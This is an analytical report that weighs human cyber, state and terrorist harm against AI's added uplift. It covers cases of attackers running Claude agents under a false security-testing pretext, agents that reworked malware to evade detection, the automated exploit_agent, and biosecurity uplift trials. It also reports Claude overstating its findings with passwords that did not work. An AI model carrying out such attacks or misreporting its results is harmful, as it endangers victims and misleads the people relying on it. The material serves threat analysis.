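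Computer Weekly's *Hostile states launched 200 attacks on UK infrastructure in five months* (2026) gives a more alarming version of the same lecture. It links all 200 incidents to hostile states and places them between January and May 2026. That would be more than nine a week, compared with about four a week if they were spread over a year. RUSI's version is probably the right one, since RUSI hosted the event. Computer Weekly's article also repeats the three-quarters figure for the past year, which is hard to reconcile with its headline.

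Either version of the number is a poor measure of damage. An incident can be anything from an intruder removed in an afternoon to an attack that forces a hospital to cancel operations. The NCSC can also count only the incidents it learns of, and state hackers often try to stay hidden. The Chinese intruders whom US authorities found inside American infrastructure had done no visible harm, yet their presence might matter more than a hundred conspicuous attacks. The damage from espionage is also hard to measure, because nobody knows how much harm a stolen weapons design or list of informants will eventually cause.

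Two attacks in 2017 give a better idea of what a state can do through computer networks. One of them, WannaCry, was a worm, a program that copies itself from computer to computer without anyone's help. In May it scrambled files on more than 200,000 computers in about 150 countries and demanded a few hundred dollars from each victim. The American and British governments blamed North Korea. In England, the health service cancelled an estimated 19,000 appointments, and the government later put the cost to the service at £92 million. A common estimate of the worldwide damage is $4 billion.

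The attackers collected only about $140,000 in ransom, less than 0.01% of the estimated damage. This gap between ransoms and damage is why the FBI's $32 million figure for ransomware is so unhelpful as a measure of harm.

WannaCry might easily have been worse. Marcus Hutchins stopped it after noticing that the worm tried to contact a web address nobody owned. He registered the address, and the worm turned out to shut down whenever it got an answer. Many victims could also have protected themselves by installing a patch that Microsoft had released two months earlier. Similarly, Horne said of British infrastructure in 2026 that many serious incidents are still possible only because basic security is missing.

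NotPetya followed in June 2017. According to the American and British governments, Russian military hackers hid it in an update to accounting software that many companies in Ukraine used to file their taxes. Once inside a company's network, it spread using stolen passwords and the Windows flaw that WannaCry had used. It looked like ransomware, but victims who paid had no way to recover their files, so its purpose was almost certainly destruction.

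The White House put the damage from NotPetya at more than $10 billion, which is a rough figure. The largest disclosed losses, at companies such as the drug maker Merck, the delivery company FedEx and the shipping line Maersk, add up to between $2 billion and $3 billion, and the rest is an estimate. But even the disclosed losses would make NotPetya one of the most expensive cyberattacks ever.

Much of this damage fell on companies outside Ukraine that were probably not the target. NotPetya even hit Rosneft, the Russian state oil company. It contained no AI, and people were clearly responsible for it, but it did a great deal of harm that its makers may not have wanted. It is a nearly decade-old precedent for the mixed cases, in which an attacker's tool does more than the attacker intended.

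### Terrorists

Terrorism is easier to measure than cybercrime in one respect, because deaths are harder to hide than losses. According to the Institute for Economics & Peace's *Global terrorism falls to a decade low but Western fatalities surge* (2026), a summary of the latest Global Terrorism Index, terrorists killed 5,582 people in 2,944 incidents in 2025, an average of about two per incident. Deaths fell 28 percent from the year before.

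Most of the victims lived far from the countries where AI is being debated. More than half of the deaths were in the Sahel, the belt of Africa just south of the Sahara, and another 1,139 were in Pakistan. Western countries had 57 deaths, up 280 percent from about 15 in 2024.

Yearly figures for individual countries vary widely, so a government that used last year's figure to plan for the next would often be badly wrong. In Burkina Faso, for example, deaths fell from 1,532 in 2024 to 846 in 2025, according to Vision of Humanity, the institute's website.

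The count also depends on the line between terrorism and civil war, which can be hard to draw in places like the Sahel. It is also often unclear who carried out an attack. The Institute for Economics & Peace's *Global Terrorism Index Briefing 2026* (2026) notes that groups are less likely to claim attacks near borders, particularly attacks on civilians. More than three quarters of all attacks in 2025 took place within 100 kilometres of a border.

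States and terrorists overlap too. The institute links Iran's Revolutionary Guard Corps, a branch of the country's armed forces, to 157 terrorist plots in 15 countries over five years. An attack by a militia that a government pays and trains could reasonably count as either a state attack or a terrorist one.

Terrorists have mostly killed with simple means such as guns, homemade bombs, knives and vehicles. In the West, people acting alone carried out 93 percent of the fatal attacks of the past five years, and the institute found them three times as likely as groups to succeed in carrying out an attack. One reason may be that a lone attacker has no accomplices to betray the plan. But a lone attacker also has less money and fewer skills, which makes a technically difficult attack less likely.

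Very few groups have tried anything more sophisticated. The best-known exception is Aum Shinrikyo, a Japanese cult with trained chemists and plenty of money, which made the nerve agent sarin and released it on the Tokyo subway in 1995. The attack killed more than a dozen people and injured thousands, but many gunmen have killed more. Armed groups have since started using drones, and the institute lists this growing use as a danger for 2026. There is no well-documented case of a terrorist group killing anyone by hacking.

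The deadliest terrorist attack in history also needed little technology. On September 11, 2001, nineteen men with knives and some flight training hijacked four airliners and killed nearly 3,000 people. The plot took money and patience, and it relied on cockpit doors that were easy to force open. Terrorist attacks therefore won't necessarily stay small just because the attackers lack advanced weapons.

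### Why a typical year is a poor guide

Criminals, terrorists and hostile states all do a large share of their damage in a few events. The Binance, Bybit and $400 million thefts add up to $8.2 billion, and Binance accounts for more than three quarters of that. An analyst who treated the previous record, Bybit, as the most that North Korean thieves could take from an exchange would have underestimated the October 2026 Binance theft by a factor of more than four.

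The same is true of deaths. At the 2025 rate, terrorists would take 52 years to kill as many people in Western countries as they killed on September 11, 2001. The database behind the Global Terrorism Index holds over 76,000 incidents, but it starts in 2007, so it omits the September 11 attacks, the deadliest of all.

Statisticians call such quantities heavy-tailed. If you measure the heights of a thousand adults, one more will barely change the average. With heavy-tailed losses, the next event can be larger than all the earlier ones combined, so an average from a quiet period will be much too low.

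Suppose, with invented numbers, that attacks of some kind cost $1 billion in an ordinary year, and that each year there is also a 5 percent chance of a disaster costing $40 billion. The expected cost is

$1 billion + 0.05 × $40 billion = $3 billion a year.

But about 60 percent of the time, ten years will pass without a disaster. An analyst who averages those ten years will get $1 billion, a third of the right answer. If exactly one disaster happens, the average will be $5 billion, which is too high.

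Researchers can roughly estimate the chance of very large events by studying how quickly events become rarer as they become larger. In 2013, Aaron Clauset and Ryan Woodard used data on deadly terrorist attacks worldwide from 1968 to 2007 to estimate that the chance of at least one attack as deadly as September 11 in that period had been between 11 and 35 percent. By their estimate, such an attack was unlikely but not extraordinary. The range is wide even with forty years of data, so considerable uncertainty remains.

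The human threat is therefore larger than a typical year suggests, and some of its rare disasters have already happened.

The table lists the Binance theft as a state attack because American authorities blame North Korea for it. For criminals, it lists the most costly attack discussed here, because so many companies keep their losses private that nobody can be sure which attack was the worst overall.

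| Attacker | Yearly harm | Worst single event | Quality of the data |
|---|---|---|---|
| Criminals | $20.9 billion in losses reported to the FBI in 2025, mostly from fraud; about 7,100 extortion attacks in Orange's count for the same year | Change Healthcare, 2024: about $3 billion | Fair for reported fraud, very poor for ransomware; almost nothing on violence that hacking makes possible |
| Hostile states | No overall figure; $6.3 billion stolen from Binance in 2026, and some 150 incidents in British infrastructure in the year to May 2026 | NotPetya, 2017: about $10 billion | Poor; many intrusions stay hidden, and spying has no clear price |
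| Terrorists | 5,582 deaths in 2025 | September 11 attacks, 2001: nearly 3,000 deaths | Fairly good for deaths, weaker on who was responsible |

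## How much has AI added to attacks by criminals and states?

WannaCry and NotPetya did their damage years before AI models could write useful programs, so AI can explain only part of the harm that human attackers do today. That part is the uplift AI gives them. Anthropic's September 2026 threat report, *Detecting and countering misuse of AI*, describes uplift in terms of speed (how quickly an attack goes from first contact to theft), scale (how many victims an attacker can handle at once) and depth (roughly how far the attacker gets into each victim's systems).

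Uplift is hard to measure because no one can observe what attackers would have done without AI. Suppose a gang would have broken into ten companies in a month without AI and breaks into fifteen with it. The uplift is five break-ins. But an AI company that catches the gang will find that the gang used its model in all fifteen, and a careless reader could attribute them all to AI.

### Where AI saves an attacker work

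Most intrusions go through similar stages:

1. The attackers pick victims and learn what they can about them, such as who works there and what software they run.
2. They get in, often with a stolen password, a deceptive email or a flaw that the victim has not patched.
3. They work out how the network is laid out and gain control of more of it.
4. They copy the valuable data, scramble it, or interfere with equipment.
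5. They profit by demanding a ransom, selling the data or passing it to the government they work for.

Much of an attacker's work is reading and writing. Attackers have to understand unfamiliar systems, write small programs for each one, compose emails in languages they may not speak, and search large numbers of stolen files for the few that matter. Language models are good at all of these. They help less with the last stage, because a model can draft a ransom demand, but the gang still has to get the victim to pay and then hide the money.

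Anthropic thinks the use of AI at every stage of an attack is more dangerous than its ability to produce new ways of breaking in, which many commentators focus on. Its investigators found attackers giving an AI a general goal, such as getting whatever data a stolen password gave access to, and leaving the details to the AI. The attackers often did not understand the victim's systems.

However, the work that AI can't speed up soon becomes the bottleneck. Suppose a gang spends 100 hours on each victim, of which 80 go to technical work and 20 to bargaining and laundering money. If AI makes the technical work ten times as fast, each victim takes

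80 ÷ 10 + 20 = 28 hours.

The gang can now handle about 3.6 times as many victims, a large gain but much less than tenfold. Even if AI did the technical work instantly, the gang would be only five times as productive. These numbers are invented too, but they show why a large speed-up in hacking need not produce an equally large rise in crime.

### The attackers Anthropic caught

The espionage campaign that Anthropic disclosed in November 2025 was the first well-documented case in which AI agents did most of the work. The hackers, whom Anthropic believes the Chinese government sponsored, targeted more than 30 organisations, according to Palo Alto Networks' *Crossing the Autonomy Threshold* (2025). They told Claude, Anthropic's AI model, that it was helping a security company test its clients' defences. By Anthropic's estimate, Claude then carried out 80 to 90 percent of the campaign, and people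 stepped in at perhaps four to six important decisions in each intrusion.

Although the attacks were highly automated, Anthropic said that the hackers succeeded in only a small number of cases. Claude also often overstated its findings, for instance by reporting passwords that did not work, so people had to check its claims. AI CERTs, a company that sells AI training, reports that some researchers have urged caution because Anthropic's account has had little independent confirmation.

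In a September 2026 report on cases from December 2025 to August 2026, Anthropic found state hackers, criminals and lone activists all running agents in much the same way as the 2025 group. Anyone can now download free software that reproduces much of that setup.

One case involved a group that Anthropic links to Russian espionage. Alexander Martin (2026) notes in *Anthropic caught Russia-linked spies using Claude in hacking operations* that the group's activity matches public reporting on Midnight Blizzard, which Western intelligence agencies consider part of Russia's foreign intelligence service. The group targeted more than 20 organisations, mostly in Ukraine and elsewhere in Europe. It copied the mailboxes of at least two makers of drone components and stole the software behind a drone's vision system. It also took more than 300,000 national identity records from a North African government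 agency.

The Russian case shows how AI can speed up attackers' work. Security products recognise malicious programs partly by features that defenders have seen before. Once defenders learned to recognise a group's tools, the group used to have to spend time and money building new ones. This group had AI agents check whether security products were detecting its tools and alter the tools until they were no longer detected. Anthropic concludes that AI has shifted the burden back onto defenders, though it adds "at least in theory" to its claim that capable attackers can now outpace them.

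AI's effect on the scale of attacks is clearest among criminals whom Anthropic suspects of belonging to ShinyHunters, a loose collective that steals data and threatens to publish it. One of them downloaded 1.8 million Android apps and had software search them for passwords that developers had left inside by mistake. Another broke into a software supplier and used that access to take data from about 200 of its customers. The same attacker also extracted over 2,100 sets of login tokens, which let their holder into an account without a password, from more than 40 organisations. The extraction took about 34 hours, and AI agents did nearly all the work.

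A third group, probably based in the Chinese city of Changsha, targeted about 50 organisations and had agents hunt for software flaws around the clock. One line of this research found more than a dozen possible zero-days in a month. Anthropic identified two of the group's members as undergraduates. One of them had been an intern at a security company and was applying for a job in offensive hacking at another, which weakens the case as evidence that AI turns beginners into spies. Such a student might have been dangerous without AI, but probably could not have threatened 50 organisations at once.

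Perhaps the best evidence that AI can replace a team is the case of a French-speaking activist who acted alone in the spring of 2026. The activist attacked political parties, media and think tanks in Europe, and took about 140,000 records, including people's political opinions, from a platform for managing political campaigns. Anthropic argues that attacks like these would have required many skilled people a year earlier. That is a judgment by experienced investigators, but they had no similar attacks without AI to compare these with.

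People chose the victims in these cases and reviewed what the agents collected, so these were human attacks, however little of the work the people did themselves.

Riley (2026) reports in *Anthropic says AI now lets lone operators run state-level hacking campaigns* that none of the intrusions relied on a novel technique, and that stolen passwords and unpatched devices appear throughout. This is true of most of what Anthropic describes. However, Claude helped develop an attack on a previously undocumented flaw in WordPress, a common program for running websites, and the activist used it to get into at least four sites.

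All the hackers used Anthropic's Haiku, Sonnet and Opus models. The company found no malicious hacking on its most capable models, Fable and Mythos, which it says have safeguards that make them much less useful for this. The report therefore covers only what attackers did with the less capable models. Anthropic also warns that the cases "aren't typical misuse", and Alexander Martin points out that the company gives no figures for the overall scale of misuse, so readers can't tell what share of malicious hacking with Claude such cases make up.

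### What Google found

Google's investigators reached similar conclusions from a different set of cases. In one intrusion in the spring of 2026, a criminal took over an organisation's cloud computers and used them to attack others, stealing thousands of passwords and other credentials. ITPro's *We can assume that all threat actors are using AI* reports that the criminal planned, built and carried out the whole operation in less than six hours, using a coding chatbot, a simple prompt and a set of written instructions for agents. The agents did the scanning and fixed problems as they came up.

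John Hultquist, the chief analyst at Google's Threat Intelligence Group, concluded that "all threat actors are using AI in some capacity". He may well be right, but that is little evidence of how much AI helps them, because even a hacker who asks a chatbot to correct the spelling in a ransom note would count as using AI.

Google made a stronger claim in November 2026. Otto (2026), in *Google says Russian-speaking hackers ran the first fully automated AI cyberattack*, describes a system of several agents that Google's researchers call "exploit_agent". It watches for patches to widely used software and compares the code before and after each one, which often reveals the flaw the patch was meant to fix. The system then drafts an exploit, a program that takes advantage of the flaw, and runs it against computers that don't yet have the patch. Data on the attackers' server suggested that the targets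 were French media, entertainment and education websites.

Google believes this is the first attack that AI ran from beginning to end. But its analysts placed the current threat at "Stage 5" of their scale, at which AI carries out several steps of an attack with at least one human operator involved (Mancini, 2026, *Google: 'The era of autonomous attacks has arrived'*). The two descriptions seem to conflict, probably because people built and started the system, then left it alone during the break-ins. One of its files contains instructions in Russian for whoever sets it up. So the attack was "fully automated" in the engineers' sense of "autonomous", and the Russian-speaking hackers are still the attackers.

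The system gives up stealth for speed, so it leaves obvious traces that investigators can find. This is a bigger problem for a spy who hopes to read a ministry's email for years than for a criminal who wants to grab data from many small websites and disappear.

### Why simple methods are still common

Orange Cyberdefense, by contrast, counted 7,500 extortion attacks and found that AI ran none of them. Charl van der Walt, who leads the research, told Wilson that AI "is not driving the security problem; it is revealing the security problems". On this view, companies are in trouble because of weaknesses that predate AI, such as old software and careless handling of passwords.

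The growth in Orange's figures supports van der Walt. From 2020 to 2025, a period that began before criminals had useful AI models, extortion attacks increased by an average of about 36 percent a year. If the rest of 2026 resembles its first nine months, the year's total will be about 41 percent higher than in 2025. That growth would be slightly faster than the earlier average, but far slower than one would expect if every gang had suddenly become several times as productive.

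The trend isn't conclusive, because growth might have slowed by now without AI, and Orange's count wouldn't show whether individual attacks had become deeper. Still, anyone who claims that AI has already transformed extortion has to explain why the total has risen so steadily.

Marcus Hutchins's view that hackers mostly use AI for phishing fits these figures. "Most attackers don't get points for style," he told Wilson. Hutchins has experience of both attack and defense, since he stopped WannaCry and served a short prison sentence for earlier hacking, but his view is an expert's impression, not based on a count he provided.

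Anthropic's figures on banned accounts seem to contradict him. The company banned 832 accounts for malicious cyber activity between March 2025 and March 2026, and 67.3 percent of them (about 560) used AI for offensive tools such as malicious software, according to Mishcon de Reya's *Anthropic's first year of AI Threat Intelligence rewrites the attacker risk model* (2026). However, malicious software is probably much easier for Anthropic to recognise than phishing. A request for an email reminding staff to update their passwords could come from a thief or an IT department, so the banned accounts may well include too few phishers. Many of the account holders may also have built tools that never harmed anyone.

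Hutchins and Orange disagree less with Google and Anthropic than the headlines suggest. Hultquist, too, says that the new attacks exploit unfixed problems with greater speed and scale rather than using "groundbreaking methods". AI can help criminals who still rely on phishing and stolen passwords, because it writes the emails and tries the passwords faster.

They also count different things. Orange looked for attacks that AI ran and did not try to measure how much AI helped in attacks that people ran. Some of ShinyHunters' thefts may well be among its 7,500 cases. In one of those thefts, agents did almost all the technical work, but people selected the victims and demanded the money, so Orange could reasonably say that AI did not run it. Orange also counts extortion, so it would normally leave out the Russian group's spying, which involves no ransom demand. Its count stops in September, before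 Google reported the fully automated attack.

Attackers have therefore probably gained unevenly from AI. A small number have gained a great deal, particularly those who already knew what they wanted to do but lacked the staff to do it. Most have gained a little, through better emails and quicker programming. A few groups with large gains would stand out in the reports of Anthropic and Google but barely affect a total of 10,000 attacks a year.

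### Finding a flaw and doing harm with it

In April 2026 Anthropic restricted access to a new model, Mythos. The company said that Mythos had become too good at finding software flaws and that Anthropic needed more time to build safeguards. The limited release also let defenders fix long-standing flaws, according to beSpacific's *GTIG AI Threat Tracker*.

The restriction is good evidence that AI had become very capable at finding flaws, because a company that sells access to its models gives up revenue by holding one back, although it also gets a good deal of publicity. Other companies' models had some of the same ability. The researchers who found decade-old flaws in PHP that August used models from OpenAI and Google, so restricting Mythos alone could not keep such discoveries from attackers.

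But a flaw does no harm until somebody uses it. The flaw has to be real, and attackers have to be able to reach it from outside. Someone has to write an exploit that works reliably on real computers, not just in a laboratory. The victim must not have patched the flaw, and the victim's other defences must fail to stop the intruder. Even then, the attacker has to find something on the computer worth stealing or breaking.

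Many attempted attacks fail. Otto reports that after developers patched two flaws in PHP on 21 October 2026, hundreds of supposed exploits appeared online within days. Most did not work, and AI had probably written them. AI made it very easy to produce code that looked like an exploit, but working exploits were still harder to produce.

Defenders can also find an exploit before attackers use it widely. In May 2026, Google announced that it had identified a zero-day exploit it believed a criminal had developed with AI, the first such exploit it had seen. The criminal had planned to use it in a wide-scale attack, but Google's *Read our new report on AI-powered threats and our latest defenses* suggests that the company's discovery may have prevented this.

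Attackers appear to be exploiting more flaws. Google counted 22 zero-days exploited in August 2026, up from an average of 11 a month earlier in the year and eight a month in 2025. This is the most worrying figure from either company because it counts flaws that attackers actually used. It is also hard to reconcile with the idea that hackers do not need zero-days, unless most of the increase comes from the leading states, which Hutchins treats as an exception. But August may have been unusual, investigators may have become better at noticing such attacks, and the count does not show how many of the exploits involved AI.

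AI's skill at finding software flaws has already caused trouble without any attacker, because organisations are discovering flaws faster than they can safely fix them. In November 2026, outages cut off access to Microsoft email in 70 countries, grounded all air traffic in the United States and disrupted a classified network at the National Security Agency. According to Wilson, American officials told reporters that the rush to update software was responsible. The damage therefore doesn't count towards the threat from either human attackers or autonomous AI.

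Publishing a patch also shows attackers where to look for the flaw it fixes. Before systems like exploit_agent, a skilled person had to study each patch to find the flaw, so many companies could safely take a few weeks to install updates. If agents can do the same work in hours, companies that are slow to update will be in danger even from flaws that developers have already fixed. But installing updates in a hurry can cause outages.

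### Freezers and water utilities

Experts told Wilson that the balance between hackers and defenders has shifted most in operational technology. Attacking industrial equipment used to take rare knowledge and months of expensive planning. The Stuxnet attackers built a physical copy of Iran's centrifuge systems to test their worm. An AI that can explain an unfamiliar control system to a hacker would remove part of this obstacle.

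In the best-known attacks on operational technology in 2026, hackers targeted refrigeration controllers made by the Danish company Danfoss. In October, they set fridges and freezers in hundreds of supermarkets to defrost (Arghire 2026, *Refrigeration Controller Hack Spoils Food Across European Supermarkets*). The first victims were mainly in France. A second wave reached other European countries three weeks later (Zorz 2026, *Second wave of refrigeration cyberattacks hits European supermarkets*).

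On 2 November, supermarkets in seven countries reported problems. Move the Needle's *Supermarket fridge cyberattacks expose refrigeration security risks* (2026) describes some of them. Freezers in a Stockholm shop reached 50°C after an attack at about 2 a.m. Carrefour had problems at 15 Belgian stores, a butcher near Antwerp lost meat worth an estimated €15,000, and Danfoss knew of at least 17 affected businesses in the Netherlands. In Ireland, monitoring systems alerted 13 stores, which took the food off sale and stayed open.

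British supermarkets pulled IT staff off other work to fix a security flaw that came to light in late October, according to *Tens of thousands of UK fridges secured from hackers in secret drive* (Ingham, 2026).

AI has not been shown to have played any part in the freezer attacks, and nothing publicly known about the method requires it. Freezers need to defrost now and then to clear ice, and in France the hackers made them defrost continuously. Misusing a normal function like this takes much less skill than Stuxnet did.

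The scale of the attacks isn't evidence of AI either. Hundreds of shops had bought similar controllers and connected them so that engineers could adjust them remotely. A hacker who learned to misuse one could misuse many others. In Ireland, the trouble affected only one refrigeration model, as one would expect if a shared weakness explains the scale.

The hackers may have used AI to find the weakness, understand the controllers or write the program that sent the commands. A warmed freezer looks the same whether a person or a model wrote the command, so investigators would need the attackers' own files or chatbot conversations to be sure.

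Wilson also mentions the hackers who compromised control systems at American water utilities in 2026, and the same uncertainty applies to them. Earlier attacks of this kind did not need AI. In November 2023, hackers whom the US government linked to Iran took control of equipment at a small water authority in Aliquippa, Pennsylvania. The attack was part of a campaign against internet-connected devices that often still had the manufacturer's default password.

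Both episodes are good evidence that human attackers can reach physical equipment and are willing to interfere with it. But neither should count as evidence that AI made attackers more capable until investigators publish more definite findings.

### What each observer can and cannot see

Anthropic and Google learn about AI misuse mainly by watching people use their models. This gives them unusually direct evidence, such as what a hacker asked for and which steps the model carried out. But an AI company sees only its own users, and it may overlook the careful ones. For example, the 832 accounts Anthropic banned are only those that its automated safeguards and investigators detected, according to Anthropic's account of the data.

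Google has a wider view because, according to CyberInsider, its September findings also draw on investigations by Mandiant, the Google unit that companies call in after a break-in. Mandiant can find traces of AI on a victim's computers even when the model wasn't Google's. However, small businesses rarely hire such investigators, and the investigators never see attacks that nobody notices.

Open-weight models are the largest gap in the evidence, because a hacker who runs one on private computers leaves no record with any developer. ITPro reports that one Chinese-linked group hosted its own model on hijacked cloud computers during a campaign against American medical facilities. The exploit_agent system combined models from leading companies with models that ran locally.

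Even on a developer's own service, an attacker can hide behind a paying customer by using a stolen API key. This is a secret code that connects software to a paid AI model, and anyone who has it can use the model at the key owner's expense. To the company that runs the model, the attack looks at first like the customer's own work. The French-speaking activist worked for a month entirely on stolen keys. Another criminal, who attacked about thirty AI companies in four days, also used keys stolen from a victim.

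Because of these gaps, the published cases probably undercount the attacks that involve AI. Other biases push towards overstating AI's role. AI companies choose their most striking cases, and it is easy to credit the model with things the hackers could have done without it. Google's November announcement also promoted its own AI security products, and Anthropic benefits if people believe that its models are powerful and its safeguards necessary. Orange also has a reason to emphasise danger because it sells security services, which makes its finding that AI ran none of the extortion attacks somewhat more credible.

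Orange sees attacks from the outside. Investigators can often tell how a gang got in, but may not know whether a person or a model entered the commands. This makes Orange's finding weak evidence about how much AI helped the people involved, though it still strongly suggests that fully automated extortion was rare up to September 2026.

The price of stolen AI access is a useful check because it doesn't depend on anyone's choice of cases. The National CIO Review's *AI Agents Are Taking Over More of the Cyberattack Workflow* reports that prices on criminal marketplaces more than doubled in 2026, which suggests that AI gives criminals an advantage. But some of the stolen access goes to resellers, whose customers may just want a cheap chatbot, so the increase doesn't show how much of the demand comes from hackers.

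## Could AI help a terrorist group or a state kill on a mass scale?

Human attackers today cause most of their losses through theft and fraud, and terrorists kill mostly with guns and bombs. A deliberate epidemic could kill far more people. The official COVID-19 death toll is about seven million, which is probably much too low. An engineered disease that killed a tenth of the official number would kill more than 100 times as many people as terrorists did in 2025.

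GovAI's *Dual Use AI Capabilities and the Risk of Bioterrorism* estimates the expected harm. (GovAI is a research organisation that studies AI policy.) Suppose that AI lets an extra 10 percent of science and engineering graduates make a virus as complex as influenza, and also helps them plan an attack. On GovAI's model, the yearly chance that a lone attacker causes an epidemic might then rise from 0.15 percent to 1.0 percent, which would add 12,000 expected deaths a year. The average epidemic in the model must therefore kill about

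12,000 ÷ 0.0085 ≈ 1.4 million people.

GovAI equates the added deaths to roughly $100 billion a year, nearly five times what Americans reported losing to online crime in 2025. This is a loose comparison, because the FBI counts stolen money while most of GovAI's figure is presumably the monetary value it assigns to lives. If AI did give that many graduates these abilities, lone attackers with germs would matter more than all the fraudsters in the FBI's figures, but most of the 12,000 deaths in the estimate depend on that assumption.

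### Aum Shinrikyo's failures with germs

Few terrorists have wanted an epidemic, which would kill their own supporters along with everyone else. Aum Shinrikyo, the cult behind the 1995 Tokyo subway attack, was an exception. Its leader, Shoko Asahara, preached that an apocalyptic war was coming. The cult had about 10,000 members in Japan and more in Russia. Some members were trained scientists, and by some estimates the cult was worth as much as $1 billion.

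The Aum Shinrikyo cult tried biological weapons first. According to The Strategist's *Aum Shinrikyo's legacy of toxic terror*, the cult set up its first weapons laboratory in 1990 and made large amounts of botulinum toxin, a poison that bacteria produce. Members sprayed it from trucks near American bases, the Imperial Palace and Japan's parliament. The toxin was harmless and nobody noticed the attacks. By 1992 the cult had moved on to anthrax, and in 1993 it released spores over a neighbourhood. Some pets and birds died and residents complained of the smell, but no people were hurt.

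The cult had more success with chemical weapons. It killed eight people with sarin in Matsumoto in 1994. Its attack in Tokyo the next year eventually killed 13 people and injured more than 5,500, according to Zanders's *Assessing the Risk of Chemical and Biological Weapons Proliferation to Terrorists*.

For *Aum Shinrikyo* (2011), Danzig, Sageman and Leighton interviewed members of the cult at length, some of them on death row, to find out why it had more success with chemical weapons than with biological ones. When the study came out, Richard Danzig, a former US Navy secretary, said that growing bacteria takes "a hands-on feel", whereas a trained chemist can follow a recipe (Global Security Newswire, *Cult Demonstrates Chemical Terrorism Threat*, 2011).

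Some of the cult's obstacles were gaps in knowledge. Its anthrax appears to have been a strain that vets use to vaccinate animals. A competent adviser might have pointed out the mistake, and an AI without safeguards could do the same today. The cult's lack of hands-on skill was a different obstacle, because someone can know how a culture should behave and still fail to notice that a batch has gone wrong.

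The cult caused much of its own trouble. Its leaders briefly dropped the main project to pursue the Ebola virus or a laser weapon. The scientists slept little, ate badly and regularly took LSD. The cult rushed even the Tokyo attack, using impure sarin, because it expected a police raid. An AI could have filled the gaps in knowledge, and perhaps helped a beginner work out why a batch had failed, but it could not have corrected Asahara's impatience.

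Aum is only one case, and NTI, a nonprofit that works on nuclear and biological threats, points out that there are few others to learn from. A calmer group with the same money might have got much further, but most groups have far less.

### How much does AI help a novice?

Researchers have tried to measure directly what AI adds. In 2023, three groups of students with no scientific training used chatbots to plan a biological attack, but the exercise had no comparison group without AI. The RAND Corporation, a think tank, then ran a trial with 45 people, all of whom had the internet and some of whom also had AI. *The Reality of AI and Biorisk* (2024) reports that plans made with AI did not score significantly higher than those made without it.

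Better models changed the results of computer-based tests. In *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks* (2026), researchers from the company Scale AI and the biosecurity nonprofit SecureBio tested novices on biology tasks of this kind. With AI, the novices performed at or above the level of experts. *A Threshold Exceedance Framework for CBRN Uplift Evaluation in Frontier Language Models* (2026), which compares trials on chemical, biological and nuclear weapons, reports that the study had 57 novices and that AI increased their accuracy 4.16-fold. However, the models often scored higher on their own than when novices used them.

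AI's effect on laboratory work is harder to test. One trial in 2025 had eight participants and found no evidence that AI helped. Another had ten, and the trend towards better results with AI could easily have been due to chance.

The best evidence comes from a much larger trial in the summer of 2025 by Active Site, a nonprofit that studies AI in biology. The trial recruited 153 people with almost no laboratory experience, most of them undergraduates (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026, *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology*). A random half could use the internet. The other half could also use the leading models from Anthropic, Google and OpenAI, without the filters that normally block dangerous questions about biology. One of these models, OpenAI's o3, had outscored 94 percent of expert virologists on troubleshooting questions in their own specialties, according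 to METR (2026), an organisation that tests AI models.

For eight weeks, the participants worked alone in a fully equipped laboratory on tasks that together resemble making a virus from its known genetic sequence. The virus was harmless. Apart from safety training, nobody showed them how to use the equipment, and they had to work out which supplies they needed.

Four of the 77 people with AI (5.2 percent) completed the three core tasks, compared with five of the 76 without it (6.6 percent). The AI group did better at four of the five individual tasks, though none of these differences was statistically significant, and more of its members reached 21 of the 22 steps the researchers tracked. Pooling the results, Hong and colleagues estimate that AI made a novice about 1.4 times as likely to succeed at a typical task. The plausible range is 0.74 to 2.62 times, so AI might have hindered people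 slightly or helped them a good deal.

The trial could not narrow the range further because so few people finished. The researchers had planned for success rates of about 19 percent without AI and 40 percent with it. At the rates they saw, they had only a 36 percent chance of detecting a doubling of the odds of success, so the lack of a significant difference is far from showing that AI had no effect.

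In some ways the participants had an easier task than real attackers would. The laboratory and supplies were already there, the researchers had split the work into separate tasks, and nobody had to hide from the police. In other ways their task was harder, since the rules barred them from studying at home or asking anyone for help, and they had less time than a determined group, which could take years.

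Participants in both groups rated YouTube as more helpful than any single AI model, which suggests they needed to see how things are done. But *Why didn't LLMs uplift novices in the lab?* (November 2026), by Rodriguez, Mak, Admans and colleagues at SecureBio and RAND, examined the transcripts and found that the models had frequently given wrong advice. Models from 2026 gave more accurate advice on the same problems.

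This makes the trial less reassuring, because better models fix bad advice, though they would do little about poor laboratory technique. Only another laboratory trial can show how much the newer advice helps a novice.

Five beginners succeeded without AI, which is also a little unnerving. *The Myth of the "Tacit Knowledge" Barrier* (Jia, Chandler Bostock and Mak, 2026) argues that the simplest route to misusing biology takes only basic laboratory skills, so governments shouldn't count on inexperience to protect them. Basic skills can still take a long time to learn, as the failures of the other 71 people in that group show.

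Evidence on newer models is thin. The *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026), from the AI company Reflection, describes a trial in which novices used either Reflection's own model, Beam, or a rival, Kimi K3, to plan the reconstruction of a dangerous virus. Reflection concluded that neither model gave novices material help. But the sample was small, one participant's result was very different from the rest, and nobody tested the plans in a laboratory. Reflection has begun laboratory trials for more capable models.

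### People who already have the training

Experts may be a greater concern than novices. An expert can tell when an AI's advice is wrong and knows what to ask next, so the same model should help an expert more.

Anthropic's tests of Claude Mythos 5 support this. The model's June 2026 system card, which reports its safety tests, describes an exercise in which six biologists, each paired with a specialist in using AI, had 16 hours to design a way of protecting crops from an engineered disease. Three of the biologists were experts in plant diseases, and the other three were general microbiologists. Two of the teams with general microbiologists beat all three teams with plant disease experts. The judges estimated that the work would have taken an average of 72.5 working days without AI.

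Six teams are very few, and the 72.5 days are only an estimate of how long a team without AI would take. The teams only wrote plans, and a plan written in two days may still take a year of experiments to carry out. Anthropic nevertheless concluded that the model "can likely accelerate well-resourced expert teams" in developing new biological weapons and make them more likely to succeed. It found the model weak at coming up with original ideas and recovering from serious mistakes. It rated the risk of catastrophe from such weapons as low, but higher than for any earlier model.

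Claude Fable 5, the public version of this model, has filters that block advanced biology. Anthropic said in August 2026 that without them, Fable 5 could give someone developing a biological weapon capabilities they couldn't find anywhere else.

*Artificial intelligence and biosecurity* (2026) applies this to different kinds of attacker. Lone attackers gain mainly information and help with troubleshooting, but still have to do the physical work. An organised group can pool skills and equipment to turn information into a working operation. Insiders, who already work in a suitable laboratory, can get around many of the checks that would stop an outsider.

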